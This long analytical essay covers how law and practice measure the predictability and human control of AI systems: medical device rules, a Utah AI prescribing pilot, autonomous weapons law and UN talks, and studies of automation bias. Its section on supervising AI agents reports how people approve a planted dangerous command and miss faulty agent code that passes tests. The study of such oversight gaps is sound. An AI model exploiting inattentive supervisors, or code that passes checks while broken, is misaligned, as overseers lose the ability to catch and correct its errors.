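The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The maker must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

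Article 15 doesn't require the same output every time. A chatbot may word its advice differently from day to day if it stays equally accurate. When software keeps learning, its outputs can also influence its later inputs, and the article requires makers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a program rates a group of patients as low-risk, and their doctors therefore order fewer tests. The records will then show fewer illnesses in that group, and a program that learns from those records will rate the group's risk even lower.

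Article 43(4) of the AI Act is Europe's counterpart to the change control plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and included them in the technical documents for the first assessment. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the maker planned for in that assessment, so ordinary retraining can avoid a new assessment too.

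The FDA's guidance is much more specific than Article 43(4). It covers test data, pass marks and what to do after a failure, while Article 43(4) is a single paragraph that leaves most of this to technical standards and the assessing bodies. A European maker could use the plan for the mole classifier almost unchanged, but couldn't be sure that every assessing body would accept the same margins.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Under the original Act they were due to start on 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply such requirements through medical device law instead.

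### Prescriptions without a visit in Utah

Utah is trying a different approach, in which doctors check a system's decisions less as it treats more patients. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

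The stages provide different kinds of control. In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, the patient may already have started the treatment by the time the physician notices a bad one. In the third, nobody reviews most prescriptions.

A hundred patients provide only modest evidence for moving to the second stage. If a system makes no errors in n cases, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. So a system that made no errors in the first 100 patients could still make about 12 bad prescriptions among the next 400. The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognise every error and that nobody changes the model during the period.

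The weekly sample would be slow to reveal a fault. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were bad, the physician would have an 18% chance of seeing a bad one each week. That may be tolerable for acne creams, because the short list prevents the worst mistakes, but it would not be for insulin.

According to Becker's, the stages depend on how many patients the system has treated. Utah could also set a maximum error rate that the system must meet before each step, as the FDA sets pass marks for retrained software, and return to full review whenever the company or its supplier changes the model. Even with the state's permission, the software may still need authorisation from the FDA, which regards software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

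## How predictable must an autonomous weapon be?

International law requires commanders to judge, before they launch an attack, whether it will be lawful. That is harder with an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, because the commander doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when. The law doesn't set a maximum error rate for these weapons. How predictable a weapon has to be depends on what it may attack, where, and for how long.

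### Three duties that require foresight

International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, has three main rules on targeting:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not aim at civilian objects, or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
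- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

A soldier with a rifle can apply these rules to one target, seconds before firing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, argues that the user of an autonomous weapon must apply them when activating it, to every strike that might follow. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user must consider the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including any changes the user could reasonably foresee.

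Distinction is hardest to apply to things whose status changes. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and remains one. A bus is a military objective only while it is used for a military purpose, such as carrying soldiers. A drone could recognise the right bus and still attack unlawfully because the soldiers had got off. People's status can change within seconds. In an example from the ICRC, a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder a weapon.

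To judge proportionality, a commander must forecast who will be near the target when the weapon strikes and what the strike will achieve. The ICRC accepts that a commander can judge several strikes together if they serve one attack, such as drones sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise the commander must be able to justify each strike separately.

Under the duty to take precautions, predictability matters more when people cannot intervene. People who can watch a weapon and stop it in time can correct some of what they failed to foresee. If it acts too fast for that, they have to rely on their forecast of what it will do. In the ICRC's view, the commander may then have to choose a slower weapon, if one is available and would reduce the harm to civilians. This assumes that supervisors will intervene, which they may not.

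### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they might approve a drone for the open sea but not for cities.

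An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, a pattern such as the shape, heat or radar signal of a type of vehicle. Reviewers therefore need to know what else could match the profile, and how the sensors perform at night, in bad weather and when jammed. The ICRC adds that a state must review the weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. Article 36 has no equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

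It also leaves the method to each state, which reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

An enemy will try to fool or disrupt an autonomous weapon by using decoys, jamming signals and disguising vehicles, a problem that testers of medical software mostly don't face. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Good results on a test range therefore probably overstate how well a weapon will work in combat.

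### Ten minutes at sea, six hours over a town

Suppose a drone circles an area, looks for missile launchers and dives on the first one it finds. Its operators can load a profile for missile boats or one for launcher trucks. In tests with either profile, it mistook a civilian boat or vehicle for a launcher once in every 10,000 that it examined. If q is that error rate and the drone examines n civilian objects, the chance that it attacks one of them is

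1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This assumes that the errors are independent and that no real launcher appears first. Suppose two fishing boats might cross the patch of sea during the mission, and 500 vehicles an hour drive through the town.

| Mission | Civilian objects examined | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea, ten minutes | 2 | 0.02% |
| Town, ten minutes | 83 | 0.8% |
| Town, six hours | 3,000 | 26% |

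The drone is the same in all three rows. Cutting its time over the town from six hours to ten minutes reduces the risk about thirtyfold, and moving it out to sea reduces the risk about fortyfold more. To make six hours over the town as safe as ten minutes at sea by improving the software alone, the developer would need an error rate of about one in 15 million. Testers would need about 45 million trials without an error to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

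Errors in the field may not be independent. If the drone mistakes one model of bakery lorry for a launcher, and the local bakery owns six of them, the drone will probably attack one before the six hours are over. The same fault would do no harm at sea, where there are no lorries.

Better recognition also does not reduce risks that depend on when the drone strikes. Suppose the drone correctly finds a launcher parked beside a school. If it is equally likely to strike at any time in the six hours, there is about a 4% chance that it will strike during the quarter of an hour when the children are leaving. The commander could remove that risk by excluding the street or ending the mission earlier.

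Limits on target type, area and duration therefore work in different ways. Restricting targets to warships or radars makes it unlikely that their legal status will change. A smaller area contains fewer things to confuse with a target, and a shorter mission leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date. These limits can also make a weapon less effective, since a drone that searches for only ten minutes may not find the launcher. Even so, armed forces already accept many of them. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC also says that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with mines the main exception.

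The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. No weapon could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since any shell can go astray. Singapore's delegate made a similar point at UN talks in September, saying that the law is concerned with the effects an attacker anticipates and doesn't require perfect prediction (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The ICRC also refers to reasonably foreseeable changes, which brings its position closer to Singapore's, but neither position sets a numerical limit on risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a 0.8% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, while a 26% chance would be very hard to defend and a 0.02% chance fairly easy.

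### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify a level, and American officials have explained that the appropriate one varies with the weapon and the situation. U.S. policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. For the drone at sea, it might be enough for a person to choose the area, the target profile and the moment of launch. Sari (2026), citing the version of 25 January 2023, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves for the operator.

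The 2023 version is more specific about testing than about judgment. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Testers must also retest a weapon after its software changes, including changes that come from machine learning.

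Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised ones that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks and don't select people as targets. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

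The waiver makes sense for a country under attack, but a weapon fielded urgently is likely to have had the least testing. The directive is the department's own policy, so it can change the directive without asking Congress.

### The Red Cross case for a ban

International humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that some autonomous weapons fall under this prohibition because their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain what they will do, and it compares launching one to firing blind. It wants a treaty that bans such weapons and any autonomous weapon that targets people, and that limits where, for how long and against which targets the rest can be used.

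How broad this ban is depends on what users must be able to "explain". The ICRC describes what they need to understand in practical terms: the sensors, the target profile, the risk of error and the ways an enemy might deceive the weapon. Similarly, someone who fires a GPS-guided bomb needs to know that the enemy can fake GPS signals, but doesn't need to be able to build a receiver. The ban would be much broader if users had to explain how billions of weights led to a strike, because no weapon that relied on a large neural network could pass.

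The ICRC also doubts that commanders can anticipate the effects of complex swarms, because testers can describe a swarm's behaviour only as a distribution of probabilities. That alone can't disqualify a weapon, since gunners also know only roughly how far from the target their shells will fall. The better objection is that a swarm that reacts to its surroundings may have a different distribution in every street, and nobody will have measured most of these distributions. The distribution for shells, by contrast, is well tested and changes little from one battlefield to the next.

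In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that AI makes weapons less predictable, particularly when it is "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different actions. However, randomness is a poor guide to the danger, because even the user of a repeatable weapon may not know what it will encounter. A landmine is completely deterministic, but the person who lays it can't know whether a soldier or a child will step on it.

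The ICRC argues that a new treaty is needed even if the law already prohibits these weapons, because states disagree about what existing law requires and earlier treaties worked best when they came before the weapons did. For example, states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. By contrast, they restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and only agreed to ban mines that people set off in 1997.

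A requirement that weapons be "sufficiently predictable" is harder to enforce than those bans, because an inspector can't tell whether a weapon meets it by looking at the weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is clearer, but less clear than the ban on anti-personnel mines, because an army could turn an anti-tank drone into an anti-personnel one by loading a different target profile.

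### The wording in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft would ban the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States should also:

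- restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example through learning in real time
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

By the group's last session, in September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the old wording could be read as requiring a person to control the weapon continuously. Another proposal was that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Singapore said this could be difficult in practice because incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't always require direct control over the weapon, but said people must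 control its effects. Bangladesh worried that accepting indirect control could reduce human involvement to a formality.

The change is defensible, because a commander can control a weapon's effects by choosing a small area and a short mission, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. But the change makes limits on area and duration more important, and Bangladesh complained that the draft was making such safeguards optional.

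The experts also had to decide which weapons the text covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Telling a weapon to attack a category of targets, such as any tank, doesn't exclude it from the definition, because the weapon still chooses which tank. The chair distinguished this from attacking a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular column of tanks.

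The report the group adopted that night doesn't mention predictability. An earlier draft had asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The December draft left out this requirement, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. The July draft restored all four terms, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said it was essential to keep them, but the final text omits them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the final text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

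Existing law still requires commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects. According to the chair, the adopted report also requires that people be able to understand those effects in different circumstances. The deletion removed the wording closest to an engineering standard. A tester can measure whether a weapon meets a stated reliability threshold, but it is much harder to measure whether a commander has understood the weapon.

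### Russia, the United States, China and the treaty states

Russia explained its position a few days later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that human control matters, but wants each state to choose the form of control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects the weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

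The United States also argues that existing law is enough and opposes a new binding treaty, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In a 2018 paper for the same UN group, it wrote that the aim should be weapons that carry out their commanders' intentions, and that automation can sometimes do this better than manual control. This position calls for specification and predictability but not constant intervention. It is a reasonable description of a good weapon, but it gives people outside the armed forces no way to tell whether a weapon meets it.

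China told the September meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the convention, by consensus. In its 2022 working paper, China had divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, a ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy.

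Austria, which wants a treaty, told the same meeting that more discussion without a commitment to negotiate would settle nothing. It argued that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that people must always remain in control. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 voting members of the convention.

### The decision of 21 November

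The convention's 128 members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them could block what the majority wanted. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

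Experts now have two years to draft rules, but states haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. Reuters counts about 100 countries in favour of binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026).

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did. That would remove the veto and let them put predictability back into the text. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would not bind some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

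### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the same disagreement arose between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic did not give in, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

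Part of the dispute was about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the leading AI models of the time were not reliable enough to power them. That objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. Pentagon officials said they didn't want weapons that operated without human involvement, so the two sides disagreed less on this than it appeared.

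The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more deeply about who should decide. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer for how a country fights. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a weapon's software mid-operation, which would be another kind of unpredictability. But a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe without taking over military policy, just as a maker of bolts can refuse to certify them for aircraft. Anthropic knew more about how its models fail, and the Pentagon knew more about the missions, but neither kind of knowledge would be enough to judge whether a particular weapon was predictable in a particular place.

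The phrase "any lawful purpose" is also a weaker safeguard when states disagree about what the law requires. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the phrase would not have excluded them.

### Would better weapons justify looser rules?

If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, banning it could cost civilian lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might come to follow the laws of war better than people, because they don't panic or seek revenge. This is a strong reason to relax limits that exist only to prevent mistakes. If the drone's error rate fell from one in 10,000 to one in a million, six hours over the town would carry a risk of about 0.3%, which is lower than the risk from ten minutes at the old rate. The danger to children leaving the school would stay the same. Three other objections depend less on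 the error rate.

One objection concerns dignity. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights expert, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and are not mortal themselves. On this view, killing someone because they matched a profile is wrong even if the match was correct. Artillery crews don't consider their victims as individuals either, which weakens the objection, though they do decide to fire at a particular place and time. The objection also applies only to weapons that target people, so it gives no reason to stop a ship's gun from shooting down a missile.

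Greater reliability could make it harder to hold anyone accountable. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though recklessness is enough in some cases. A commander who sends out a drone that often fails may be reckless, but one who sends out a drone with an excellent record, which then destroys an ambulance for reasons nobody can find, has probably committed no crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is wrong to use weapons that can leave nobody justly responsible for a death, which is Matthias's responsibility gap applied to war. The December draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but a court would still look for a person with a guilty mind. A state can pay compensation even if nobody is guilty, and more reliable weapons would destroy fewer ambulances. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much punishing individuals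 matters compared with reducing the number of victims.

Escalation is the hardest of the three to address with better engineering. Two countries might each have a defence system that works almost perfectly in its own tests. If one system fires at a drone that has strayed across a border, the other may respond within seconds, before anyone in either capital knows what happened. Neither country can properly test how the two systems will behave together, because each keeps its software secret from the other. A commander can limit the danger by keeping the weapon away from the enemy's systems or requiring a person to approve the first shot.

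## Does a human supervisor actually control the system?

Requiring a person to approve a weapon's first shot helps only if that person can tell whether the weapon should fire. Other rules also depend on the supervisor's judgment. Utah's pilot relies on physicians to notice bad prescriptions, and the FDA exempts some software from review because doctors can check the basis for its recommendations. But experiments show that people with the power to stop a system often don't know when they should.

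### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
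- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The clause on automation bias requires very little. A paragraph in the manual might make supervisors aware of the problem, but nobody has to show that they resist it. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. If both people are looking at the same suggested match, they may make the same mistake, so the second check adds less protection than it seems to.

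According to Cooley, an EU regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed these duties and the Act's accuracy requirements. An annotated copy of *Article 14* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products covered by Annex I.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2025, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them, and all had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3%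 for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, or about 28 points on the three altered cases if the errors affected only those.

So awareness of the risk, which Article 14 requires, didn't fully protect them. But because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show how much of the gap came from misleading advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

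Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

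Following advice helps when the advice is usually good. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The main difference from the Pakistani trial was the quality of the advice. The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians were still less accurate than the AI even with its help.

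The same counts show how well the doctors worked as supervisors. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and its supervisor corrects a share c of those mistakes but wrongly rejects a share f of the right answers. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

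The AI alone got 12.5% of the exam questions wrong. These doctors left 66.3% of its wrong answers uncorrected and rejected 10.4% of its right ones, which gives an error rate of about 17.4% (0.125 × 0.663 + 0.875 × 0.104). Supervision reduces errors only if ec > (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its wrong answers that the supervisor corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the supervisor rejects. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and its supervisor catches 40% of the mistakes, rejecting 1% of its right answers makes the result worse. However, each exam question had one correct answer, and an AI may do less well with real patients.

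People and machines can also do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that the combination usually did worse than the better of the two, but tended to do better than both when the people outperformed the machine on their own. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time.

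Averages can hide poor supervision when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with lung pathologists in which the AI improved more readings than it worsened. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and its mistakes led pathologists into error in 12 of them. That is only about 0.2% of all readings, but a tenth of those where there was a mistake to catch.

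Showing doctors the basis for an answer doesn't guarantee that they can check it. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but they show a weakness in any test that relies on doctors reviewing sources, because the system selects the sources they see.

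### People who supervise AI agents

Some AI agents ask permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. The researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

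*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its finished work and must supervise it as it runs. Anthropic's study suggests that having people approve each step isn't reliable either, because they stop reading the requests.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults passed the automatic checks, which participants had been warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. A supervisor therefore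 needs skill in the work being supervised, and experience with the tool does not replace it.

Professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they would have missed the faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

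A better display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected with so few participants. The extra confidence is more worrying, because a confident supervisor has less reason to check again.

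### The Patriot missiles

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify targets and fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units in that campaign, so almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

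On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the decision was difficult. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly wasn't working, and the Patriot crew lacked one set of identification codes. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

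Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check the system's decisions before it fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In an incident described in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fired without any further order, and its missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F-18.

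In 1992, Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, warned the Army about the system's automatic mode. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

### Blame and legitimacy

American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias.

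*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest person takes the blame when a system they could barely control fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. A rule that treats the presence of a supervisor as control can create such a zone, because it identifies someone to blame before anything has gone wrong.

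Supervisors are sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. But the driver's fault doesn't show that it was reasonable for Uber to rely on one person to stay alert in a car that mostly drove itself.

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify flawed tools. *State v. Loomis* (2016) is an example. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose method is secret, as long as they received written warnings and the score didn't determine the sentence. The court accepted the scores because judges had discretion over how to use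 them, though nobody had shown that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public reviews the proposal. This order is sensible, but Green doesn't show that decisions would be better without the algorithm, since judges who have no risk score must still guess who will reoffend.

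### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven don't define control as having someone at the controls. In 2018 they proposed two conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

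The Patriot that hit the Tornado failed the tracking condition. The crew had a strong reason not to shoot down a British aircraft, but the system couldn't respond to that reason because it had classified the aircraft as a missile. It's also doubtful that the system met the tracing condition. Tests had shown that it misclassified targets, but Hawley found that the crews' training never included this information, so the people operating the system didn't understand the danger.

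Neither condition requires constant supervision. A battery that couldn't fire into a route that friendly aircraft use might track its commander's reasons better than one with a hurried crew. The theory is harder to use as a legal test, because it doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, or whose reasons matter when a hospital and a patient want different things.

### What effective supervision needs

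A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows that oversight can work. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect, and a program gives each case a risk score. For a time, the program miscalculated some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Patriot crew, who had almost no information independent of their system, the workers had details from the caller and could consult the family's records.

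Supervisors also need enough time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though the repair itself may account for part of the difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

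If a decision can't wait, people have to control it beforehand, as commanders do when they limit a weapon's area and targets. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits and agreed on a plan before the agent started. This may hold people's attention better than a stream of permission requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, although they may reject a plan because they want something else.

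A stop button gives supervisors authority only if they know what each command will do and can use the button without being punished for every false alarm. The officer in the F-18 case either didn't know or forgot what the commands would do.

Practice matters most when failures are rare. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with "unbriefed surprises". Airports already add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screeners notice.

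### When supervision should count as control

A rule could use the same method and count supervision as control only if supervisors caught enough planted errors during ordinary work, at their normal pace and without knowing which cases were tests. The test would also have to record how often they rejected correct outputs, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error. For a system that makes decisions, the final results should be better with the supervisor than without.

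The rule should also require that the supervisor have a source of information other than the system, and that there be a safe default if the supervisor doesn't respond in time. For a recruitment tool, the default could be to leave an application undecided. An air-defence crew may have no safe default, since holding fire could also lead to deaths.

Article 14 could support much of this, because it requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. A court or standards body could interpret that word as requiring evidence of performance, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

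If supervisors can't pass such a test, the law should treat the system as unsupervised and require its behaviour to be predictable enough without them. Hawley similarly described the Patriot with an inadequately trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system". Supervisors who never had the time or information to intervene should not be blamed for failing to.

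## Who measures controllability, and who has to prove it?

Somebody has to run tests like the one with planted errors, and the law has to decide who loses if nobody does. The harder control is to measure, the more the outcome depends on who has to prove it. In copyright, a user who can't show control over an output usually gets no rights in it. In a negligence case, an injured person who can't show what the developer should have done differently gets no compensation. A maker that can't show how well its medical software performs can't sell it.

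| Field | Who tests | Usual evidence | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
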